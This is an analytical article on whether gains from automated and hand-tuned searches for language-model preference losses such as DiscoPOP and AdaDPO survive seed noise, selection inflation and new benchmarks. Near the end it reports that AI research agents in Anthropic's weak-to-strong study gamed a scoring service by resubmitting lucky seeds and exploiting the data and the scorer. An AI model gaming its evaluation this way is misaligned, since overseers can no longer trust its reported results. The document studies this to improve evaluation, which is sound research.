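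The last of those figures needs some caution because the reported standard errors for the length-controlled summary results all round to zero. Also, when Lu and colleagues compared the summaries with the SFT model's instead, two methods with different raw win rates both scored exactly 50.0 per cent after the length correction. On raw win rates against the human summaries, DPO (88.27), PADLL (88.54) and DiscoPOP (87.63) are within sampling error of each other. The summaries therefore give no sign that the search improved on DPO, but they are weaker evidence that it made things worse.

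A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Over the seven losses, the rank correlation between MT-Bench and AlpacaEval is 0.14 when AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as the baseline and −0.25 when it uses the SFT model. A loss's rank on MT-Bench was therefore almost no help in predicting its rank on AlpacaEval.

Seven points prove little, because a correlation across so few has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The seven also come from the top of a list of a hundred and lie within 0.078 of each other. A range that narrow would hide a relationship even if MT-Bench ranked the full hundred quite well. MT-Bench could identify bad losses, such as one with a botched form of label smoothing that scored 6.425.

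AlpacaEval did distinguish the seven. Its two rankings, against GPT-4 and against the SFT model, correlate at 0.86, and the win rates against GPT-4 span almost 5 points with standard errors of about 0.7. The trained models therefore differed in how GPT-4 Turbo rated them on those prompts, but the MT-Bench ranking did not reflect those differences.

### How much of the MT-Bench gain could be luck?

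Lu and colleagues trained one model with each loss in the printed log and scored it once, so the log contains no direct measure of noise. But they did score two DPO models, their own and the official checkpoint from Hugging Face, the company behind the training recipe.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval vs GPT-4 (%) | AlpacaEval vs SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | 7.888 | 12.81 | 63.34 |
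| DPO, official checkpoint | 7.810 | 14.73 | 59.88 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 14.78 | 65.18 |

The same loss and recipe gave MT-Bench scores 0.078 apart, the same as the gap between the best and worst of the seven discovered losses. The search winner beat DPO by 0.090, or about 14 points in total across the 160 ratings that make up the score.

If two runs differ only by noise, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 times σ, so this pair suggests that σ is about 0.055. Among a hundred equally good losses, the top score would then exceed their true quality by 2.51 × 0.055, or about 0.14, on average. That is more than DBAQL's lead, so the search could have produced this winner even if every loss had been exactly as good as DPO.

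This is a very rough calculation. A single pair of runs is compatible with any σ from about 0.025 upwards, and at the bottom of that range the expected inflation is only 0.06, which would leave a third of the gain unexplained. Hugging Face may also have used slightly different software. And the hundred losses clearly weren't equally good, so fewer than a hundred had a realistic chance of winning. If twenty had been as good as DPO and the rest had no chance, the expected inflation would be about 0.10.

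Evidence in the printed log suggests more noise. GPT-4's first candidate was DPO with a margin of 0.1 subtracted from ρ. This shifts βρ by 0.005, which changes any pair's gradient weight by at most half a per cent. The candidate was effectively a third DPO run, and it scored 7.709. Together, the three scores suggest a σ of about 0.09 and an inflation of about 0.22.

Later in the run, GPT-4 made a similar change to PADLL, the one candidate that had beaten DPO. PADLL multiplies the DPO penalty by 0.9, or by 0.45 if the pair has moved the wrong way. The new version subtracted a margin of 0.2 from ρ and was otherwise the same. The score fell from 7.941 to 7.613. Part of that fall is expected after a lucky high score. GPT-4 concluded that the margin had been too punitive and tried another idea.

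DBAQL may be close to a DPO run. It mixes a logistic and an exponential loss, and the weight on the logistic part depends on how much ρ varies within a batch. Once the variance passes 4.6, that weight is above 99 per cent, and the loss is essentially DPO with β raised from 0.05 to 0.056. The variance probably passes that point early in training. If so, it is hard to see why DBAQL would beat DPO on MT-Bench or do 9 points worse on AlpacaEval against the SFT model. Either the first few updates matter a great deal or training runs vary much more than the two DPO checkpoints suggest.

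Lu and colleagues could have measured the noise of their evaluation directly with ten DPO runs that used different seeds, which would have taken about five hours on the machine they were already using. *EvoRank* (2026), a paper on using language models to search for better ranking systems, advises developers to measure this noise before they start the search.

### The case that DiscoPOP transfers

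DiscoPOP came sixth of the seven on MT-Bench, only four or five marks ahead of DPO, so selection inflation on MT-Bench is a weak argument against it. Lu and colleagues chose it for its results elsewhere and for its unusual shape. On AlpacaEval, its raw win rate against GPT-4 was 13.21 per cent, compared with 11.23 for DPO, and it had the best length-controlled win rate of any method against the SFT model. On the summaries, it came closer to DPO than the other six did.

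These results are also somewhat inflated because the researchers used them to help choose a loss. The inflation is up to 1.35σ if all seven losses are equally good and the researchers choose using a single test.

Against GPT-4, the second official DPO model has a length-controlled win rate of 14.73 per cent, almost the same as DiscoPOP's 14.78. Against the SFT model, DiscoPOP is 1.8 points ahead of the better DPO checkpoint, but the two DPO checkpoints are 3.5 points apart. The standard errors of about 0.3 cover only chance variation in the prompts, not differences between checkpoints, so DiscoPOP's lead is less convincing than they suggest.

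Versions of GPT-4 graded MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and the summaries, so agreement between these tests counts for less than it seems to.

The exception is the film-review task, which used data from IMDb. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, to continue the opening words of a review in a positive tone. A separate sentiment classifier scored the results. They also measured how far each model had drifted from its reference model, since a method can always get more reward by drifting further. With β at 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP got more reward than DPO with less drift. At β of 0.05 and 0.1, it also slightly outperformed SLiC, AQFL and PADLL. This is the best evidence that DiscoPOP transfers, because the model, the data and the grader were all new. However, the task is narrow, and the results are averaged over ten rounds of generated text rather than ten training runs.

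In the same experiment, DiscoPOP failed to converge when β was 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. At 0.01 the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. At 2.5 and 5 the loss spiked and training collapsed. Lu and colleagues think this is probably because the search had used only β = 0.05.

The formula helps explain the low end. The bump occurs at the same values of βρ for every β. The loss begins to favour the preferred answer only when ρ reaches 1.4 with β = 0.05, or 7.2 with β = 0.01, so at the smaller β the model must move ρ five times as far against the slope of the loss.

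GPT-4's original code depended even more on the value of β, an example of the dependence on one setting described in the previous section. In five of the seven losses, including DiscoPOP, GPT-4 had left β out of part of the calculation. This made no difference during the search because β never changed. The researchers added the constant 0.05 afterwards so that the formulas would behave sensibly at other values of β.

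Lu and colleagues also tried the method on a simpler problem, image classification, and the results were more clearly positive. GPT-4 searched for losses, and each was scored after a classifier had trained with it for five passes through the data. The three best losses still worked with other network designs and with training runs of 100 passes.

No other group seems to have published a rerun of DPO and DiscoPOP over several seeds. Until someone does, it is reasonable to believe that DiscoPOP is about as good as DPO at the β used in the search, and possibly a little better. The search gives much less reason to prefer DBAQL, even though it had the highest MT-Bench score.

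### Later searches for preference losses

A search with a more trustworthy score can still produce a loss that fails elsewhere. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, searched for preference losses in a physics simulator, where they could compute the true reward and needed no judge. In their main task, a simulated four-legged robot that could already walk had to learn to walk without using one leg. The training data were 1,280 pairs of walks, with one walk in each pair marked as preferred. At each step, an evolutionary method trained 256 robots with slightly different losses and scored each robot on 100 walks.

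The search worked well on the robot. With 30 per cent of the preference labels flipped, the best discovered loss scored 3,417 points, compared with 2,049 for the best established method. Both figures are averages over 25 newly trained robots, so luck in selecting the loss can't explain a gap that large. The same loss also beat every established method on clean data.

The researchers then used the discovered losses to train language models. A restricted search, which kept DPO's logistic function and varied the rest, had rediscovered an existing method called CPO, and its losses performed about as well as CPO. The losses from a more flexible search had done best on the robot but performed poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suspect that these losses had overfitted to the robot task. The robot's training data covered most of what the robot could do, so a loss could safely push hard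 on every pair, whereas preference data for a language model cover only a tiny part of what it can write. The robot task had also used only a small range of the loss function's inputs, and the function's shape was irregular outside that range.

Alfano and colleagues had more success with TA-MPO, a loss they built by hand from what they had learned. Like the discovered losses, it keeps updating the model on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. It also starts by training the model to imitate the preferred answers, then switches to comparing pairs as training goes on. They tried three schedules for the switch. The AlpacaEval columns give length-controlled win rates against GPT-4, judged by an open model, Llama 3.1 70B.

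| Method | Robot, clean labels | Robot, 10% of labels flipped | AlpacaEval, Gemma, first dataset (%) | AlpacaEval, Gemma, second dataset (%) | AlpacaEval, Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 3,082 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 29.5 |
| TA-MPO, steady switch | 3,577 | 3,106 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| TA-MPO, slow start | 3,625 | 3,443 | 23.2 | 29.6 | 27.7 |
| TA-MPO, late switch | 3,352 | 2,725 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 30.6 |

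On all four robot datasets, the slow start ranked first, the steady switch second and the late switch last. The order was reversed in all three language-model set-ups. Choosing the schedule on the robot would have produced a loss worse than DPO in every AlpacaEval column. The late switch beat DPO by about one point in two of the three columns, but AlpacaEval is also the benchmark on which it outperformed the other schedules.

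Alfano and colleagues conclude that their insights transferred, and some evidence supports this. PADLL and DiscoPOP, which came from an unrelated search, also put more relative weight on pairs that are already moving in the right direction. The results of the direct test are less clear. They varied the margin in SimPO, a loss with no reference model, so that training would keep pushing preferred and rejected responses apart for longer. Raising the margin from 0 to 5 increased the length-controlled win rate from 26.1 to 28.2 per cent on one dataset but left it at about 25 per cent on the other.

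Some newer searches score each candidate under more than one condition, which should penalise losses that suit only one. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) uses a similar evolutionary method to find a new way of limiting how far a language model drifts during reinforcement learning, and averages each candidate's score over several maths or programming tasks. *AutoPref* (2026) has a language model write preference losses for systems that solve combinatorial problems such as route planning. It tests each loss by briefly training two systems, one untrained and one partly trained, because a loss tested only on an untrained system could score well by speeding up early learning even if progress later stalled. It also discards near-copies of earlier candidates so that the search doesn't waste trials on small variations of one lucky idea. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) widens the search from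 the loss to the whole reinforcement-learning algorithm for a language model, which gives the search more to improve but also more ways to overfit its benchmark.

The broadest test so far found only mild overfitting. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on three open language models invent learning algorithms using some datasets, then scored the algorithms on hidden ones. None of the 14 subject areas was preference training. On chess-style ratings, the standard human-designed algorithms rose from 1,129 on the visible datasets to 1,144 on the hidden ones, while the strongest agent fell from 1,031 to 998. Goldie and colleagues call this a sign of overfitting, but it is a faint one because the uncertainty ranges overlap and one of the three agents moved the other way.

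In a more telling second experiment, they tuned an agent's instructions on between 1 and 30 tasks, then tested it on new tasks from the same subject areas. The version tuned on 5 tasks had the highest rating on visible datasets, 1,063, but only 978 on hidden ones. The version tuned on 30 tasks was rated 1,047 on visible datasets and 1,067 on hidden ones, so choosing by visible rating would have kept the 5-task version even though it did worse on hidden datasets.

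Researchers still do much of the searching by hand, often with AlpacaEval as the main measure. *AlphaPO* (2025) changes the shape of the reward in SimPO and reports detailed results from the best run of each method. On Mistral 7B, it beat SimPO by 3.3 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval but by only 0.2 on Arena-Hard, where the uncertainty is about 2 points either way. On Llama 3 8B, the gains were 3.3 points on AlpacaEval and 1.8 on Arena-Hard. The advantage may be partly specific to AlpacaEval, or Arena-Hard may be too imprecise to show it.

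*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty to DPO and reports a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 46.35 per cent with Llama 3 8B, ahead of the three methods it compares. That was the highest score in a grid search whose settings are ranked by the same metric. The next-best setting scored 45.14, and the best settings for two other kinds of penalty scored 43.94 and 41.36. Because the reported result is the maximum of a search on the same benchmark, some of it is likely to be selection inflation.

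## Do preference losses differ by more than the noise?

A search can find a better loss only if some of the losses it tries really are better. By the shrinkage formula, the smaller the true differences between candidates are relative to the noise, the more of the winner's lead is luck. The DiscoPOP search couldn't show how large these differences are for preference losses, because it trained only one model with each loss. Measuring them requires training several models with each loss under the same conditions.

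Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 losses, DPO and 19 variants. Every run started from the same model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Instruct, and used the same preference pairs. These pairs came from the model's own answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Li trained with each loss on five seeds and scored the results on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, using a program rather than a judge model to check the final number.

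### Twenty losses, five seeds each

Eleven variants averaged higher than DPO and eight averaged lower. The table shows some of them.

| Loss | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation over seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
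| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one would look significant by chance even if all the losses were equal. Li therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.26 per cent. Only SimPO still differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. Li concludes that people can safely use plain DPO and that researchers should put less effort into new loss functions, whose gains are negligible compared with those from better data, larger models or a different type of training. Li likens the result to a 2018 study in which most variants of a well-known image generator failed to beat the original.

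The data don't support Li's claim that five seeds are enough to detect a one-point difference 80 per cent of the time. Even ORPO's four-point lead was not significant on the corrected test. If both losses vary as much between seeds as DPO did, the true difference must be about 8 points for five seeds to give that detection rate. Detecting a one-point difference as reliably would take about 150 runs of each loss.

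The table also contains evidence that the losses differ. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, which are far below the rest, the other 18 averages have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Single runs of the same loss also have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so if all 18 losses were equally good, their five-run averages would have a standard deviation of only 1.1, less than half what Li found. Subtracting the noise leaves true differences with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. On these figures, about 80 per cent of a loss's lead over the average is real when it is measured over five runs, but only 45 per cent when it is measured in one. Some of the 2.2 points may reflect which problems happened to be in the test.

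A bug makes the size of the noise uncertain. Li's software didn't pass the seed to the part that shuffles the training data, so runs with different seeds saw the same data in the same order. In the study's main comparison, three DPO runs all scored 51.18 per cent, which made it look as if there was no noise. After Li fixed the bug, the scores fell to 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22. In the comparison of 20 losses, 12 each ended training with the same loss value on all five seeds, which suggests the same bug, though it is unclear why their accuracies still varied.

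The one significant result may come from a poor setting. Li used the same β of 0.1 for SimPO as for DPO. SimPO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of a word), multiplied by β, and trains the model to score the preferred answer higher by a margin γ, which Li set to 0.5. To reach that margin with β at 0.1, the preferred answer's tokens must be about 150 times as probable, on average, as the rejected answer's. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, found that SimPO did best with β at 2.5 in all four of their set-ups. At that value and their typical margin of 1.2, the preferred answer's tokens need to be only 1.6 times as probable.

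### Loss, training method and model size

Li ranks the choices a developer faces by how much they change GSM8K accuracy. Model size changes it by about 50 points, the type of training by 10, using online reinforcement learning instead of offline preference training by 9, and the loss function by 1. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training and earns a reward for good ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, models trained this way reached 58.0 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for DPO.

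The order is plausible, but the largest and smallest figures need careful interpretation. The 50 points mostly reflect differences between the starting models, whose scores already rise from 20 per cent at the smallest size to 76 per cent at the largest. The 1 point is similar to the 1.2-point gap between DPO, IPO and KTO before Li fixed the bug. In the corrected runs, the gap is 3.2 points, and the worst IPO run beats the best DPO run by 2.4 points.

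Results on chat benchmarks also suggest that the loss matters less than other choices. In *AlphaDPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on two preference datasets, the second with answers ranked by a better reward model. Switching to the second dataset raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 40.2 to 51.9 per cent. Their new loss beat the best older one by about 3 points on either dataset.

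Li's study covers a single family of models, none above 7 billion parameters, and compares all 20 losses only at 1.5 billion. Its main measure is accuracy on school maths, which is unlikely to show the benefit of a loss designed to cope with inconsistent human raters or to discourage long-winded answers.

The accuracy gains also hardly transferred to other tests. On GSM8K, scores from five training methods at 1.5 billion parameters spanned 19.3 points. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same models' scores spanned 0.54 points, which is less than the sampling error of a single score. That range is too small to rank the methods, though Li describes the changed order on MATH as a reversal. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models all averaged within 0.3 points of the starting model.

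### Rankings that reverse with model size

Li repeated the comparison for a few methods at other sizes. In the table, SFT means further fine-tuning on correct solutions instead of preference training. GSM8K normally requires the answer in a set format, and the last column gives the score when the program accepts any format.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
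| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The ranking of the losses almost exactly reverses between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with a rank correlation of −0.9. SimPO goes from last to first and SFT from first to last. A search on the small model, which takes much less compute to train, would therefore have discarded the loss that scores highest on the large model.

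SimPO's rise is partly due to the required answer format. When the scoring program accepts any format, SimPO drops to fourth at 7 billion parameters, only 0.7 points above SFT, and DPO comes first. The reversal between SFT and DPO persists under this looser scoring, with DPO 5 points behind on the small model and 5 points ahead on the large one. The format requirement also lowers the scores at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model gets 62.9 per cent of the problems right but puts the answer in the required format for only a few.

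Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights, and trained the smaller models in full. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li ran three methods both ways at 3 billion parameters and found little difference. This makes LoRA an unlikely explanation, but the check could easily have missed an effect because most answers failed on format.

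### Tuning is a search by hand

Li gave each loss one fixed setting, but most papers that propose a loss try several settings for each method and report the best. This adds a search over settings to whatever search produced the loss.

*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a known imbalance in DPO, which lowers the probability of the rejected answer faster than it raises that of the preferred one. AdaDPO gives the preferred answer more weight as the gap between the two grows. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with both DPO and AdaDPO at every combination of four learning rates and four values of β, then evaluated all 32 models on three benchmarks. They reported each method's best result and call this standard practice in the field.

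| Best of 16 settings | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%), with 95% interval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.4 | 44.5 | 42.9 (41.1–44.6) | 8.01 |
| AdaDPO | 48.3 | 46.1 | 41.5 (39.7–43.1) | 8.03 |

AlpacaEval was used both to choose the settings and to report the result, so both methods' scores on it are probably too high. If all 16 settings were equally good, the best score would exceed their true quality by 1.77σ on average. Both methods had 16 tries, so this inflation should largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, but by luck alone the two best scores would still typically differ by about three quarters of σ. On Arena-Hard, DPO is slightly ahead and the intervals overlap. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues treat that result as a tie, and do the same for MT-Bench.

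AdaDPO may also have had extra tuning attempts. It caps the added weight, and the researchers compared seven values of the cap on AlpacaEval. The value used in their main experiments, 2, scored highest. Raising the cap to 2.5 lowered the length-controlled win rate by 3.7 points, about twice AdaDPO's lead over DPO.

The full grid is better evidence than the two maxima. At matched settings, AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of 16 cases. If each case were an independent coin toss, a score of 13 or more would happen about 1 per cent of the time. But the cases aren't independent, because the same judge scored all the models on the same prompts. On raw win rate, AdaDPO led in 9 of 16. It seems to do slightly better on AlpacaEval when length is controlled for, and there is little sign of a broader gain.

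### Unequal budgets

When one method gets more tries than another, the inflation no longer cancels. The table shows the average lead that the method with more tries would have if every setting of both methods were equally good.

| Settings tried for the baseline | Settings tried for the new loss | Expected false lead, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 30 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.48 |
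| 1 | 16 | 1.77 |

The top row matches the first stage of tuning by Pan and colleagues, who drew on the ranges in the original SimPO paper. They tried seven values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, then varied the learning rate for the two best settings of each. SimPO gets more tries because it has an extra hyperparameter, but the additional tries give it only a small false lead over DPO.

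The next two rows come from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*. They warn that earlier papers may have made their baselines look weak by tuning them too little, and say their own paper tunes every method comprehensively. Yet they list 2 loss settings for DPO, 6 for SimPO and 30 for their own version of SimPO, besides a search over eight learning rates. Their version limits how far the probability of the preferred answer can fall. With Mistral 7B, it beat ordinary SimPO by 3.9 points on AlpacaEval and lost to it by 7.7 on Arena-Hard. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.6 points ahead on AlpacaEval and level on Arena-Hard. They don't claim much of a gain in win rate, and mainly argue that their version reaches the same win rate while lowering the preferred answer's probability less.

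A larger tuning budget gives a method more chances at a lucky score, but it also makes finding a setting that really is better more likely. The resulting model keeps that advantage on new tests, but the advantage comes from the tuning, and the baseline might have gained as much from the same effort.

This may be one reason why papers disagree about whether SimPO beats DPO. Wu and colleagues, who say they tuned every baseline thoroughly, found SimPO ahead on length-controlled AlpacaEval in all four of their set-ups, by 2 to 10 points. Pan and colleagues found it ahead by 2.6 and 9.9 points when they started from base models they had fine-tuned themselves, but behind by 2.5 and 0.5 when they started from ready-made chat models. They suggest that SimPO lost its lead because the paired answers used for the chat models were closer in length, so its length correction had less effect. Najafi and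 Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, found DPO ahead in all their experiments and couldn't reproduce SimPO's advantage.

### What the best win rate can cost

Najafi and Fyshe also measured how picking the setting with the highest win rate affects a model's other abilities. They tested their own loss, MMPO, which raises the combined probability of both answers in a pair while giving the preferred one more weight. They trained models of four sizes for five passes through the data at three values of β. After each pass they measured the win rate against the SFT model on AlpacaEval's prompts, averaged over two judge models, and the accuracy on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the results for a model with 360 million parameters.

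| Checkpoint chosen for | DPO win rate (%) | DPO accuracy (%) | MMPO win rate (%) | MMPO accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest win rate | 71.8 | 35.0 | 67.5 | 36.5 |
| Highest accuracy | 57.1 | 36.6 | 66.5 | 36.6 |

DPO's 71.8 per cent was the best win rate of any method at this size, but its accuracy at that checkpoint was 1.5 points lower than MMPO's. The choice of checkpoint largely accounts for this. DPO could match MMPO's accuracy at another checkpoint, where its win rate was almost 15 points lower. A paper that reported only the best win rate would have ranked DPO first without showing its lower accuracy.

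The researchers tuned the settings on a validation split of the preference data instead of on win rates, measuring how often the model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. This avoids selection inflation on AlpacaEval, but it didn't reliably find a good setting. The smallest β, 0.01, scored best on this measure at every model size. With that β, DPO's win rate over the five passes fell from 71.8 to 53.2 per cent on the 360-million-parameter model and from about 45 to 12 per cent on a 1-billion-parameter model.

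### New losses that kept their lead

Some gains are too consistent for selection inflation to be the likely explanation. Pan and colleagues trained a model with DPO or SimPO, then retrained the original SFT model with DPO, using the first trained model as the reference. They did this with both methods on four starting models. The second model beat the first in all eight cases on length-controlled AlpacaEval, by 1.1 to 5.0 points, and in seven of eight on Arena-Hard. Extra training doesn't explain the gains, since a second pass of ordinary DPO helped much less in one test and lowered the score in another. Pan and colleagues report no repeats with different seeds, but chance alone would rarely produce such consistent gains.

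Wu and colleagues' AlphaDPO loss adjusts SimPO's margin for each pair. It had the best length-controlled AlpacaEval score in all four set-ups, ahead of the next method by 1.0 to 3.1 points, and the best or second-best win rate on Arena-Hard. The researchers acknowledge that the two benchmarks need different settings for the best results, so a model tuned for one might do less well on the other, which weakens the evidence of transfer.

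MMPO has the largest lead, and its lead depends least on tuning. Its best win rate was 67.3 per cent on the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 51.5 for DPO, and 68.1 on a 135-million-parameter model, compared with 16.3. On the smallest model, DPO lost to its own starting point at every setting, while MMPO's results barely changed with β, so a lucky choice of setting can't explain the gap. But on the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, where Najafi and Fyshe had to use LoRA, DPO's best checkpoint was ahead by 1.2 points on win rate and 2.6 points on accuracy.

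## Do fixes found by automated alignment researchers carry over to new tests?

Most of the searches described so far varied only the loss function. Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme gave AI agents far more freedom. These agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers, invent complete training methods, write the code, train models and use the scores to decide what to try next. In Li's experiments, the type of training changed the results much more than the choice of loss did, so a search over whole methods can improve results more than a search over losses, but it also has more ways to overfit its benchmark.

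### Learning from a weaker model

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student a base model with 4 billion, both from Alibaba's Qwen family. In the main task a model had to pick the better of two chat answers. The researchers measured success as the performance gap recovered:

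gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling were 80 per cent, a student at 65 per cent would have recovered 0.25 of the gap between them.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

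Wen and colleagues report both figures on a test set they call held-out, which combines questions from the same sources as the training data with questions from two other benchmarks. The agents never received the labels, but they could send predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, and it returned the gap recovered on that test set each time. The agents used these scores to choose their next steps, so the test set was in effect a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge.

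In the extreme case, an agent trained a method with many seeds, kept the highest-scoring model, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Lucky gains add up under this kind of adaptive reuse. Capping submissions stopped this only when the cap was very tight, such as ten over hundreds of hours. The agents also exploited the datasets and the scoring service in other ways. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

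For luck alone to explain the whole difference between 0.23 and 0.97, the test would have to be very noisy. The best of a thousand equally good candidates scores 3.24σ too high on average, so σ would have to be about 0.23, nearly a quarter of the distance between teacher and ceiling. Adaptive selection can inflate scores more than this calculation allows for, so data that the search never used gives stronger evidence.

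The researchers applied two of the methods found on chat data to two new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths problems and to coding problems were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code. The code result was about half the method's original gain, but about twice what the human-tuned methods managed on code. The second method recovered 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

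A trial at production scale found no clear gain. Wen and colleagues tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be right, partly from the strong model's leaning towards one answer, and then trains on corrected labels. On the production data, that leaning was too slight to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they failed to elicit it because they asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B.

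Anthropic describes the method that failed on a production model as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 in the search. If the full report is right, nobody has tried the most effective method, which recovered 0.97, on a production model, and the failure is weak evidence of how it would perform there.

On maths and code, some methods that exploited accidental patterns in the data also did well on the questions the researchers had chosen to be different, because those questions contained the same patterns. This limits what such tests can show. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents several datasets and domains during the search and testing the resulting methods on entirely new ones.

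### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), put much of that advice into practice. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. For each kind, five agents had up to 48 hours to improve a small open model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Each method could train for about 30 minutes on one GPU. Agents could choose the training objective and build the data, but they could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark questions. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 56 per cent mainly used supervised fine-tuning and 28 per cent used preference losses such as DPO and IPO.

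Each failure had three to five search benchmarks. For each benchmark b, the score was the share of headroom closed:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

A model's headroom on a benchmark is the gap between its baseline, which is its score before the new training, and a perfect score of 1. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half its headroom. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for n benchmarks is the nth root of their product, so the overall score is zero if any share is zero. The researchers also gave a score of zero if any benchmark fell below its baseline. A method that closes 90 per cent of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, while one that closes 30 per cent on all three scores 30 per cent. Under an ordinary average, the first method would score 60 per cent and the second 30 per cent.

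This scoring rule makes it hard to score well by improving on only one benchmark, but the overall score is sensitive to luck on the weakest one. The best sycophancy method had an overall score of 26 per cent. It closed 68 per cent of the headroom on one benchmark and 33 per cent on another, which implies about 8 per cent on the third. The benchmarks average about 200 questions. For a model that starts at 50 per cent, the sampling error on 200 questions is about 7 per cent of the headroom. If luck raised the weakest benchmark from 8 to 15 per cent, the overall score would rise from 26 to 32 per cent.

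The table gives the headroom closed by the best method for each failure, and the new conditions under which the researchers tested it.

| Failure | Headroom closed in the search (%) | Held-out benchmark | Size of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (pursuing a proxy for the goal) | 96 | Text adventures where reward conflicts with ethics | 2× |
| Deception under pressure | 82 | A different deception benchmark | 4.5× |
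| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79 | Attacks on an agent that uses tools | 2× |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67 | A new family of attacks | 1.8×, another model family |
| Social bias | 60 | Scenes with two people in new occupations | 2×, another model family |
| Privacy violation | 57 | An unused part of a search benchmark | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41 | Unused games from a search benchmark | 4.7×, another model family |
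| Hallucination (claims the source doesn't support) | 40 | Checking summaries for consistency | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39 | Science questions | 2×, another model family |
| Sycophancy (caving to the user's opinion) | 26 | False premises, with repeated pushback | 2× |

In a follow-up that bears directly on the search for objectives, Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with restrictions on what the agents could change. With plain supervised fine-tuning and only public data, the best method closed 6.0 per cent of the headroom. Letting the agents build their own data didn't help; the best score was 4.5 per cent. When they could also use self-distillation, which trains the model towards the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, the best score rose to 18.7 per cent. With no restrictions, it reached 26.4 per cent.

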